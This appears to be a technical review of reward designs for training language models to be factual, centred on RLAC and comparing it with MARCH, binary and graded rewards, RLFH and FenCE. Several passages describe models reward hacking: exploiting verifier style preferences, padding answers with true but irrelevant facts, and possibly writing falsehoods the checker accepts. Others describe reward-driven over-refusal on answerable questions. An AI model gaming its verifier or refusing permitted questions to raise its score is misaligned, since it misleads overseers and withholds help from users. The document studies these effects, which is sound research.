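- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 left the reward sensitive to writing style, and the general quality of answers fell.
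- Counting only contradicted claims as errors made the reward less sensitive to failed searches, but the model learned to write true statements that were less relevant.
- Asking the same verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles.

A binary reward alone doesn't prevent padding. Under the first variation, an answer with 51% of its claims supported would pass, so the model could still make a failing answer pass by adding true sentences. Chen and colleagues' reward requires the whole answer to be free of contradictions, so adding true sentences can't help it pass.

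In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a strict reward also worked better than a graded one for answers based on supplied documents. The strict reward is 0 if every checked number in an answer matches the documents and −1 otherwise. The graded reward subtracts the share of numbers that are wrong. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.3% on seven tests of faithfulness and question answering when trained with the strict reward, and 55.5% with the graded one. These scores are probably somewhat high because the researchers used the same tests to choose the best checkpoint.

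They also found that rewards of −1 and 0 worked much better than 0 and 1, averaging 59.1% versus 50.4%. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answers are best, so the difference must come from how their algorithm, PPO, learns. Li and colleagues suggest that correct answers were too rare early in training for a reward of 1 to provide much contrast. The finding shouldn't carry over to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, or to DPO, which uses only the order of the answers.

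A weakness of strict rewards is that they favour saying less. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims has a 35% chance of being entirely true, and an answer with twenty has only a 12% chance. Chen and colleagues' model produced very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was weak, but a stronger penalty prevented this. In *MARCH*, the number of questions raised about each answer fell during training, and an instruction to raise at least three largely stopped the decline.

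RLAC combines features of both designs. Each verdict is all-or-nothing, but because the critic sometimes misses errors, a response with some false claims still earns partial credit on average. Padding a response with true filler would help against a critic that chose claims at random, because some of the checks would fall on the filler. It helps much less against a critic that can pick out the doubtful claims, which is another reason to train the critic.

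### Opposed or shared rewards

RLAC gives the two models opposed rewards, so whatever one gains, the other loses. This is a zero-sum game, since the rewards add up to zero after subtracting a constant. The critic gains nothing by approving an answer, so the two models can't both gain by agreeing on a falsehood.

Opposed rewards also have drawbacks. The critic gets a reward of 1 whenever the verifier confirms an accusation, even wrongly, so training encourages it to look for true claims that the verifier tends to reject. The critic also can't report that an answer has no errors, because its prompt requires it to name exactly one. If the answer is flawless, every critique should fail, which leaves no pairs to learn from, so the critic never learns to recognise a sound answer.

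*MARCH* uses a shared reward instead. A solver answers a question from a set of documents. A proposer turns each important number in the answer into a question, such as how many people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025. A checker answers these questions from the documents without seeing the solver's answer, and a majority vote over several attempts decides each result. If all the checker's numbers match the solver's, both models receive 0. Otherwise, both receive −1.

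Because this reward depends on agreement, the two roles could earn it by making the same mistake. Hiding the answer from the checker makes that less likely, because the checker can't copy what the solver wrote, but both can still misread a document in the same way. No outside judge settles disagreements, so if the solver is right and the checker is wrong, both lose the reward.

Training the checker as well as the solver had mixed effects. With general training questions, it raised average accuracy on three question-answering tests from 31.6% to 37.8%. But it barely changed scores on three tests of hallucination, and it lowered the score on a fourth, Facts Grounding, from 80.1% to 76.6%. With biomedical training questions, all of these measures improved. The number of questions raised about each answer fell faster when both models were trained, which fits the idea that a shared reward encourages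 both to avoid difficult claims.

Other schemes give each role a separate reward without making the rewards opposite. In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026), the critic decides whether to object to an output, and the generator then decides whether to revise it. The critic earns reward for useful objections and loses it for needless ones and for missed errors. Unlike RLAC's critic, it can therefore do well by not objecting to a correct answer. But applying these penalties requires knowing whether the output is correct, which is hard to establish for a long biography.

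*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* goes further towards cooperation. It rewards valid, well-targeted critiques that the generator adopts in its revision, and it alternates between updating the critic and the generator for three rounds. This suits a critic meant to help with rewriting. It would suit a verifier-gated reward less well, because a critique can expose a real error that the generator doesn't know how to correct.

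### One model or two

RLAC's generator and critic start as copies of one model but have separate parameters. Since each also needs a reference copy for DPO, training uses four sets of parameters. *MARCH* trains one model in all three of its roles, which saves memory and means that learning to check can directly improve the model's answers.

Separate parameters make it easier for the critic to stop sharing the generator's mistakes, because the critic trains on thousands of verdicts based on Wikipedia. What it learns about which claims tend to be false stays in its own parameters, and the generator benefits only through the rewards. If one model played both roles in a zero-sum game, each update for one role could also undo some of what the other had learned. Wu and colleagues did not test shared parameters, so we don't know how much the separation contributes to RLAC's results.

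*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) also starts two roles from the same base model and trains each for its own task, but it aims to produce a better detector. The generator writes claims that a supplied document doesn't support and learns to make them hard to detect, while the detector learns to catch them. This gives the detector a steady supply of difficult examples with known labels. RLAC's critic encounters only the errors its generator makes, which become rarer as training succeeds. Adding some deliberately corrupted biographies to the critic's training could maintain its ability to detect errors, if the planted errors resemble real ones.

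## Results on biographies and medical answers

RLAC's main test was on short biographies, with a smaller one on medical conditions. In both, the trained models made far fewer unsupported claims than the untrained ones. They also did slightly better than models trained by checking every claim, but chance and measurement error could explain much of that lead.

### How the biography experiment worked

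Wu and colleagues took 170 people from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies and used 120 for training and 50 for testing. The prompt required exactly four or eight sentences. The generators were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

They compared RLAC with two other sources of reward. FactTune-FS, from Tian and colleagues, checks every claim and prefers biographies with a higher share of supported claims. ArmoRM is a learned reward model that gives each biography a single score without looking anything up. All three methods used several rounds of DPO with ten answers per prompt, so they differed mainly in how they chose the better biography.

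FActScore then counted the correct and incorrect claims in biographies of the 50 test people. A claim counts as incorrect if FActScore finds no support for it in Wikipedia. The counts are averages per biography.

| Model and length | Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, four sentences | None | 10.07 | 6.43 | 0.610 |
| | ArmoRM | 14.54 | 8.69 | 0.626 |
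| | FactTune-FS | 10.66 | 3.48 | 0.754 |
| | RLAC | 10.54 | 3.04 | 0.776 |
| 4B, eight sentences | None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| | ArmoRM | 21.02 | 10.02 | 0.677 |
| | FactTune-FS | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 |
| | RLAC | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| 8B, four sentences | None | 12.65 | 5.53 | 0.696 |
| | ArmoRM | 12.96 | 6.86 | 0.654 |
| | FactTune-FS | 13.31 | 3.63 | 0.786 |
| | RLAC | 13.14 | 3.37 | 0.796 |
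| 8B, eight sentences | None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 |
| | ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 |
| | FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 |
| | RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 |

RLAC's largest gain was for the 8B model at eight sentences, where it raised precision from 0.653 to 0.889 and cut incorrect claims from 11.97 to 3.03 per biography. Exhaustive checking reached a precision of 0.867 and kept slightly more correct claims than RLAC (25.10 against 24.33). It kept slightly more in three of the four settings overall, so RLAC's higher precision in those three comes entirely from making fewer incorrect claims.

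The ArmoRM results show why the counts matter as well as the precision. In four-sentence outputs from the 4B model, training on ArmoRM's scores added about four correct claims and two incorrect ones. This raised the number of claims by about 40% but hardly improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues consider this reward hacking. But ArmoRM is a weak baseline for this task because it scores answers by fixed general criteria. A reward model trained on fact-checking verdicts would have been a harder test of whether RLAC needs its lookups.

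### What the generator learned

The generator never sees the Wikipedia passages used to reach a verdict, and the people in the test set don't appear in its training prompts, so training can't have taught it facts about them. It must have learned a way of choosing which claims to make that carries over to new people.

The counts fit this explanation. At eight sentences, the untrained 8B model made about 34.5 claims per biography, or 4.3 per sentence, and the RLAC model made about 27.4, or 3.4 per sentence. Incorrect claims fell by 8.9 while correct ones rose by only 1.8, so about four fifths of the drop in incorrect claims came from making fewer claims rather than replacing incorrect ones with correct ones. The biographies became less detailed but much more reliable. The small rise in correct claims suggests that the model also used its knowledge somewhat better.

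RLAC's formal goal is an answer with no errors, but the paper doesn't report how many biographies met it. If incorrect claims were scattered at random, about 5% of RLAC's eight-sentence biographies from the 8B model would have none, compared with about 2% after exhaustive checking. The real shares are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in biographies of obscure people. Even so, most biographies must have contained at least one claim that FActScore would reject.

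### The same tool trains and grades

FActScore's checking component provided the verdicts during training, and FActScore was also used to score the test. A generator that learned to omit true facts that the checker tends to reject would therefore score higher without becoming more truthful.

To estimate this effect roughly, suppose the checker is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. About 2.4 of the untrained 8B model's claims would then be true but marked incorrect. Leaving out only those would raise its precision from 0.653 to about 0.70, a fifth of the gain that Wu and colleagues report. The rest would most likely come from the model making fewer false claims, but the published counts can't rule out that it learned to write falsehoods the checker accepts.

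The comparison with exhaustive checking is fairer in this respect, because FactTune-FS also trained on FActScore's verdicts. But both methods' error counts are close to the limit of what the checker can measure. A checker that is right 90% of the time would report about 2.7 incorrect claims in a flawless biography of 27 claims, which is not far below RLAC's 3.03. A small difference in how often each model's true claims fail the check could account for the gap between 3.03 and 3.84. Wu and colleagues don't report how accurate the checker was on these biographies or which language model it used.

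Human ratings of a few hundred claims would have helped settle both questions, but neither the first version of the paper nor the conference version includes any for the biographies. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether the models trained on biographies got worse at other tasks, such as following instructions or solving math problems. A model that learned to be cautious when writing biographies might become too cautious on other tasks, and these experiments wouldn't show it.

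The choice of people also makes the claims easier to verify, because all 170 have a Wikipedia article. For a person with a very short article or none, the same check would reject many true claims, and the reward would mostly train the generator to say little.

### The early dip and the run with random verdicts

Precision in the main 8B run dipped early, while the untrained critic was still accusing many true or trivial statements. Accusing true statements does harm because the verifier sometimes rejects them. If a critic accused only true claims and the verifier wrongly rejected 10% of them, about a third of the biographies would fail at least one of their four checks. DPO would then train the generator to prefer some biographies over others based only on the verifier's errors.

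The dip in precision was only 0.012, and some of it may be chance, because precision had a standard deviation of 0.006 across three measurements of the untrained 4B model.

When random labels replaced the verifier's output, the 4B model's precision on eight-sentence biographies fell slightly, from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after. Correct claims per biography barely changed, from 19.62 to 19.84, and incorrect claims rose from 12.08 to 12.83.

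This is a useful control because it kept the rest of the procedure, including the generator's training on its own biographies and the critic's accusations. None of that improved accuracy by itself, so the rise to 0.817 in the ordinary run must depend on the information in the verdicts. Wu and colleagues also conclude that unreliable verdicts destabilise training, but the evidence for that is weaker, since a drop of 0.012 in a single run is about what chance could produce.

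Random labels are also an extreme case, since a real verifier is right most of the time and its mistakes follow patterns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. Some conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough and others that certain errors cause training to collapse, but the review finds that separating random from systematic errors resolves most of the disagreement. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which examines systematic errors, notes that verifiers based on language models often accept wrong answers. A run in which the verifier made realistic, systematic mistakes would test RLAC's robustness better than the run with random labels.

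### Repeated runs and a second model family

Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-sentence experiment with the 4B model three times, using different random seeds for the order of the data and the sampling of biographies. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.03 ± 0.41 | 12.05 ± 0.19 | 0.616 ± 0.006 |
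| ArmoRM | 22.51 ± 1.00 | 9.39 ± 0.58 | 0.705 ± 0.013 |
| FactTune-FS | 21.67 ± 0.79 | 5.66 ± 0.48 | 0.793 ± 0.017 |
| RLAC | 21.45 ± 0.31 | 4.37 ± 0.48 | 0.831 ± 0.016 |

The gain over the untrained model is more than ten times the standard deviation, so variation between runs clearly doesn't explain it. RLAC's lead of 0.038 over exhaustive checking is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is at the edge of conventional statistical significance with three runs per method. The two methods kept about the same number of correct claims.

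The best-known result, 0.889 against 0.867 for the 8B model, compares one run of each method. If the 8B model varies between runs as much as the 4B model does, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.023. The reported gap of 0.022 is no larger than that, so it is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger because RLAC scored higher in all four settings, although its lead for the 8B model at four sentences was only 0.010.

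The variation between seeds also doesn't capture the uncertainty from having only 50 test people. If precision varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 50 of them has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing the methods on the same people removes some of this uncertainty, but the paper doesn't give the individual scores needed to calculate how much.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different developer. They report the results only as curves, which show that accuracy rose during training and that RLAC again needed fewer checks than exhaustive checking. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on something specific to the Qwen models. However, all the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and before this training they got between 30% and 39% of their claims wrong, as measured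 by FActScore. A much larger model with web search makes fewer and subtler errors, which are harder for both the critic and the verifier to identify.

### Medical conditions

For the second domain, Wu and colleagues sampled 170 common medical conditions from Wikipedia and again used 120 for training and 50 for testing. They built this set because Tian and colleagues had not released theirs. Qwen3-4B wrote eight sentences about each condition.

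| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 3.38 | 0.909 |
| ArmoRM | 35.1 | 2.36 | 0.937 |
| FactTune-FS | 34.2 | 1.99 | 0.945 |
| RLAC | 35.2 | 1.67 | 0.955 |

On medical answers, RLAC halved the number of incorrect claims and slightly increased the number of correct ones. The total number of claims hardly changed, unlike on biographies, so making fewer claims can't explain the improvement. If errors were distributed randomly across answers, the share of answers with no errors would rise from about 3% to 19%.

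The test is less informative about which method is best. The untrained model already scored 0.909, and ArmoRM, which doesn't look anything up, achieved about 60% of RLAC's gain. Over 50 answers, the model trained with RLAC made about 84 incorrect claims and the one trained with exhaustive checking made about 100, in one run each. Some of the claims counted as incorrect will actually be true. If the checker wrongly rejected 3% of true claims, it would report about one error per answer of this length even if every claim were true.

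Wu and colleagues take the result as evidence that RLAC works regardless of the domain. It shows that the procedure can succeed on a second kind of text. But the medical model was trained on medical topics, so the experiment doesn't test whether training a model on biographies makes it more accurate about medicine, which a developer of a general assistant would want to know. The medical conditions were also common ones with Wikipedia articles. FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a wrong date of discovery, and the paper reports no review of the answers by clinicians.

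### What the saving in checks leaves out

RLAC's largest biography run made 4,800 checks per round for 16 rounds, or 76,800 in total. Exhaustive checking required 438,949 checks for the same task, 5.7 times as many.

The number of rounds for exhaustive checking isn't published, so it is estimated below from the number of claims per answer, with each claim checked once. The estimates assume 17 claims in a four-sentence biography, 30 in an eight-sentence biography and 37 in a medical answer.

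| Experiment | RLAC checks | RLAC rounds | Exhaustive checks | Exhaustive rounds (estimate) | Ratio of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, four sentences | 57,600 | 12 | 214,911 | 10 to 11 | 3.7 |
| 4B, eight sentences | 48,000 | 10 | 341,657 | 9 to 10 | 7.1 |
| 8B, four sentences | 38,400 | 8 | 168,735 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 8B, eight sentences | 76,800 | 16 | 438,949 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 4B, medical | 76,800 | 16 | 524,329 | 12 | 6.8 |

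RLAC needs fewer checks mostly because it checks four claims per answer rather than 17 or more, so the saving grows with answer length. The extra training rounds it needs offset part of this saving. To reach a precision of 0.84 with the 8B model, RLAC made about 67,000 checks, which works out to 14 rounds, while exhaustive checking made about 368,000 over roughly 10 rounds. Each extra round also requires writing another 1,200 biographies and updating the models again.

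The stopping points also call for some caution, because RLAC's runs lasted from 8 to 16 rounds and the paper gives no rule for when to stop. If the 8B model reached 0.84 after 14 rounds and 0.889 after 16, the last two rounds added about five points, more than twice RLAC's final lead over exhaustive checking. Choosing the final round based on test scores would favour whichever method's scores fluctuated more.

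The count of checks also omits much of the work. The critic reads each biography and writes four critiques, and an entailment test confirms that each claim it disputes is in the text. An eight-sentence biography therefore takes about 12 model calls: four critiques, four entailment tests and four lookups. Exhaustive checking needs about 30 lookups and perhaps eight more calls to split the sentences into claims. RLAC thus makes about a third as many calls in total, compared with a 7.5-fold reduction in lookups. It must also train the critic and keep a reference copy of it in memory, which exhaustive checking doesn't require. Wu and colleagues don't report the total compute used or the training time.

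Whether RLAC's savings justify training a second model depends on the price of a check. RLAC saved about 362,000 checks in the largest run. At a tenth of a cent each, that is $362, and training the second model could easily cost more. At $0.21 each, the cheaper of the two DeepFact-Eval prices, the savings are about $76,000. RLAC therefore makes most sense with a slow, thorough verifier, but the experiments used a cheap one.

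There is also no run that checks four randomly chosen claims per biography without a critic, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from the critic's skill and how much from checking fewer claims. The closest evidence is the run with a frozen critic, which reached similar precision (0.825) but produced fewer correct claims.

In the code experiments, RLAC raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the dataset's own tests. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

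### Later uses and replication

No independent group appears to have repeated the biography or medical experiments by December 2026. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. They reimplemented RLAC as a baseline, but used it on questions about sentiment, humour, intent and preference, whose answers can't be checked against an encyclopedia. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes another way to make long answers more factual and compares it with a VeriScore reward and the all-or-nothing reward of Chen and colleagues, but not with RLAC.

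Replication matters here because gains in this field don't always reappear. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran FactGRPO, a method with a graded reward. Over 400 training steps, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of general questions, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed. The rerun had a smaller training budget than the original, and its investigators had predicted a much smaller gain in advance, so it doesn't refute the published result, but it suggests that such gains can depend heavily on the scale of training. RLAC's biography runs used only 120 prompts and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so another group could repeat them in full and have people check a sample of the claims.

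## Comparison with rewards that check every claim

The critic in *RLAC* is useful only because checking claims costs money and the checks are sometimes wrong. If checks were free and always right, a program could check every claim and reward only flawless answers.

Wrong verdicts do the most damage when a single failed claim forfeits the whole reward. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently of one another. A biography with 27 claims, all true, then has a 44% chance of passing if the verifier checks every claim, and an 89% chance if it checks only four. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, the chances are 6% and 66%. The real advantage of checking four is smaller, because a critic picks doubtful claims, which verifiers probably misjudge more often. A graded reward such as factual precision mostly avoids the problem, because a wrongly rejected claim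 lowers the score only by that claim's share. Schemes that check the whole answer therefore need a graded reward or some other way to limit the damage from wrong rejections.

### Strict and graded rewards

Chen and colleagues kept the reward strict but limited false alarms by counting only contradictions as errors. In their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with the eight best-matching passages from web pages collected in advance. A correct answer therefore can't fail just because the search finds nothing relevant.

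They prefer this rule to a graded score because it is harder to exploit, and it also covers short questions. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The first four columns show the percentage of claims or answers that were wrong, so lower is better. PopQA consists of short factual questions, and GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice science questions. VeriScore is the graded reward.

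| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
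| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward and VeriScore did about equally well on WildHallucinations, a second test of long answers. The binary reward's lead was largest on short questions, where the trained model learned to abstain on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA. Because it abstained, the model also gave fewer correct answers. The published rates imply a drop from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge.

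The general quality judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

The drop in AlpacaEval under VeriScore is the main evidence that graded rewards harm answers, but a different version of the reward avoided it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B at Meta with a reward based on VeriScore. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims have support, a correctly formatted answer earns

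$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

The first term is close to factual precision and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer *y* to the untrained model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. It guards against a problem that appeared in early runs. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

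The experiments tested different weights on six sets of open-ended questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
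| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu$ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest precision also produced the least useful answers, which contained many general facts that didn't address the question. Adding the relevance term to precision lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate above 50%. The main model was trained without a detail term, but it made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model.

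As Chen and colleagues describe it, their VeriScore baseline had no relevance term, so its poor AlpacaEval score may reflect that omission more than the use of a graded reward. They stopped training when a checkpoint fell more than 10% on any general test, which helped preserve the binary model's abilities. The VeriScore model finished 22.8% below its starting score on AlpacaEval, so either the rule didn't apply to that run or the drop came between checkpoints. Neither team compared the binary reward with Meta's full formula.

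Other comparisons are also mixed. A strict reward worked clearly better in *MARCH*, but Wang and colleagues found that a graded reward made claims slightly more accurate, with little benefit for whole answers. Strict rewards don't seem to be better in general. The result depends on what else is in the reward and whether accuracy is measured per claim or per answer.

### Is checking everything still too expensive?

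The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds. Checking needed 32 H100 GPUs, as many as they used to update the model. A large company can therefore check every claim during training, and a critic that selects which claims to check would mainly save it hardware and search fees.

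The binary reward needs even fewer model calls than RLAC, one per answer instead of about 12. But that one call has to judge the whole answer from eight passages, and those passages might not mention the one false claim. A critic names a specific claim to search for. That could be a good reason to keep the critic even when verifier calls take little compute, although nobody has compared the two methods on the same answers.

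### Shorter answers and refusals

With the binary reward, the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). Almost all of the improvement therefore came from leaving out false claims.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty. Their reward for long answers is

$$f(y) = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

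where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 only if the reference material supports every claim, $p_{\text{format}}$ penalises garbled or repetitive text, and $p_{\text{density}}$ penalises thin answers. A flawless but minimal answer still earns 0.8, while a rich answer with one error earns 0 at best. For short questions, a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so the model gains by guessing only if it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

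They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and used GPT-OSS-120B to judge the answers. The table gives results for the Qwen3-4B version that also had to summarise its reasoning for the judge.

| Test | Answers counted as flawless | Accurate claims | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 |
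| Facts Grounding (supplied documents) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |

Refusals inflate the biography result, because a refusal makes no claims and so counts as flawless. In human evaluation, the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these prompts. Refusals would then account for about 30 of the 44.2 percentage points, leaving about 14% of prompts with an error-free biography, or roughly one in five of the biographies the model attempted. MiMo-7B refused about 20% of the prompts, and its best run had 21.2% flawless answers, so refusals could explain nearly all of its gain.

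Two other attempts to keep answers detailed also fell short. The first rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, possibly because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, which did increase it, but accuracy fell.

The trained models' caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model didn't identify any of the unanswerable questions. Effects on other abilities varied. In the runs with summarised reasoning, MiMo-7B's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.2% to 52.5%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 50.0% to 47.5%.

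These results make it harder to predict how RLAC would behave in ordinary use. If the number of sentences weren't fixed, its critic might push the generator towards shorter answers or refusals too.

### Using the verdict on each claim

Exhaustive checking also shows where the errors are, which a single reward for the whole answer ignores. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, used that information in a method called RLFH. The model splits its own answer into statements and compares each one with Wikipedia passages. It then gives one of five verdicts, from correct to wrong, with separate labels for hedged statements and for those it can't verify. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5. The reward for truthfulness is

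$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(\text{verdict})\,|g(\text{informativeness})|$$

where *f* is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and *g* gives important statements more weight. The program matches each statement to the original text and attaches the reward to the token where the statement ends. A second reward, for each sentence, grows with the logarithm of the sentence's total informativeness, so each additional statement adds less.

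Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA, SQuADv2 and biographies. Average precision rose from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewarding smaller parts of the answer worked better. Llama's average precision was 0.647 with one reward for the whole answer, 0.669 with a reward for each sentence, and 0.686 with a reward for each statement. This suggests that RLAC wastes useful information, because its critic identifies the sentence that contains the error, but DPO then makes the entire biography less likely, including the true sentences.

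Using the model as its own judge mattered less. For Qwen, a frozen copy of the model worked as well as the current version (both 0.668), and a frozen Llama judge gave 0.666. All of these judges read Wikipedia, which probably matters more than the choice of model. A weaker judge, DeepSeekV2-Lite, gave 0.643.

The choice of judge had a larger effect on length. Llama's biographies averaged 17.3 correct claims when Llama judged itself and 6.8 when a frozen Qwen model was the judge. Refusals also rose. Qwen answered 73% of the biography prompts before training and 59% after, so part of its improvement came from refusing harder prompts.

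Xie and colleagues used the critiques to rewrite answers. Their evaluator, FenCE, is a version of Llama3-8B that labels each claim using search tools and explains the label. To train it, they had a larger model write explanations for claims that people had labelled, and kept an explanation only if the larger model's label matched the human one.

FenCE then helps produce training data for a generator. When FenCE rejects a claim, the program prompts the generator, without showing it any evidence, to judge whether the claim is factual. If the generator replies "unknown", it deletes the claim. Otherwise, it corrects the claim using FenCE's critique. The deletions keep obscure facts that the generator barely knows out of the training data, since earlier research found that training on such facts can increase hallucination. FenCE scores the original and revised answers, and the generator trains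 on the best ones before a round of DPO.

The results for Llama3-8B on FActScore biographies separate the effect of a better evaluator from the effect of the revisions.

| Training | Correct claims | Errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 51.0% |
| FactTune-FS, with an untrained evaluator | 18.77 | 13.34 | 58.5% |
| FactTune-FS, with FenCE and its tools | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.9% |
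| The same, with false claims corrected | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.4% |
| The same, with false claims corrected or deleted | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.4% |

The full method leads FactTune-FS by 7.0 points. The better evaluator accounts for about 2.4 of those points and the revisions for about 4.5. A critique therefore seems more valuable when it helps produce a better answer than when it only ranks existing ones. RLAC's generator never uses its critic's reasons.

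The trained generator wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones. It also refused more often when asked about obscure people, and almost never refused when asked about famous ones. Further rounds of revision kept improving the training answers, but test results stopped improving after the third round.

### When the evidence is in supplied text

If an answer should come entirely from supplied text, the main risk is that the model checking it will simply agree with it. *MARCH* reduces this risk by hiding the answer from the checker. Li and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B without reference answers.

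The share of answers consistent with their documents rose from 55.2% to 75.2% on average across RAGTruth and FaithBench, two tests of faithfulness to sources. On Facts Grounding, the score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% after training on biomedical questions. The prompts check only numbers, so the improvement in summaries and other text suggests the model learned to follow its documents more closely in general.

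It's unclear how much hiding the answer contributed, because Li and colleagues didn't test a checker that could see it, though they varied the reward, the base model and which roles they trained. The untrained model was also weak at question answering. Its average accuracy was 19.3%, which rose to 35.7% with *MARCH* alone, 44.7% with ordinary training on predicted human preferences, and 49.6% with both. The hallucination tests don't include a comparison with ordinary training, so some of the improvement there might also have come from it.

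*KuaFu*, by Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), gives the judge more information than the generator. The system, built at Tencent, answers questions about what people have viewed or bought. To save computing time, it compresses each item in a person's history into a few vectors. The generator sees only these vectors, while the judge reads the original text. The reward for an answer *y* is

$$r(y) = b(\text{completeness}) - \sum_{c=1}^{4} w_c\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ contains error type } c\,]$$

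where *b* is a bonus for completeness. The penalty $w_c$ is 0.45 for fabrication, 0.24 each for wrong dates and faulty reasoning, and 0.07 for missing something that is in the history. An answer with five fabrications loses no more than an answer with one.

These weights favour caution. Suppose the history appears to contain a certain product, but there is a probability *p* that it does not. Naming the product lowers the expected reward by 0.45*p*, while denying that it is there lowers it by 0.07(1 − *p*). Leaving aside the completeness bonus, denial gives the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above about 13%.

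On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers containing a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share that were fully correct rose from 56.0% to 90.0%. Missed items rose by 1.5 points, as would be expected from the weights, but the share of complete answers stayed at about 91%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than the training judge, scored the answers. Human raters checked a subset and found nearly the same drop in fabrication, 28.4 points compared with GPT-5.5's 29.0. The human check makes this result better evidence than results that rely only on automatic scoring.

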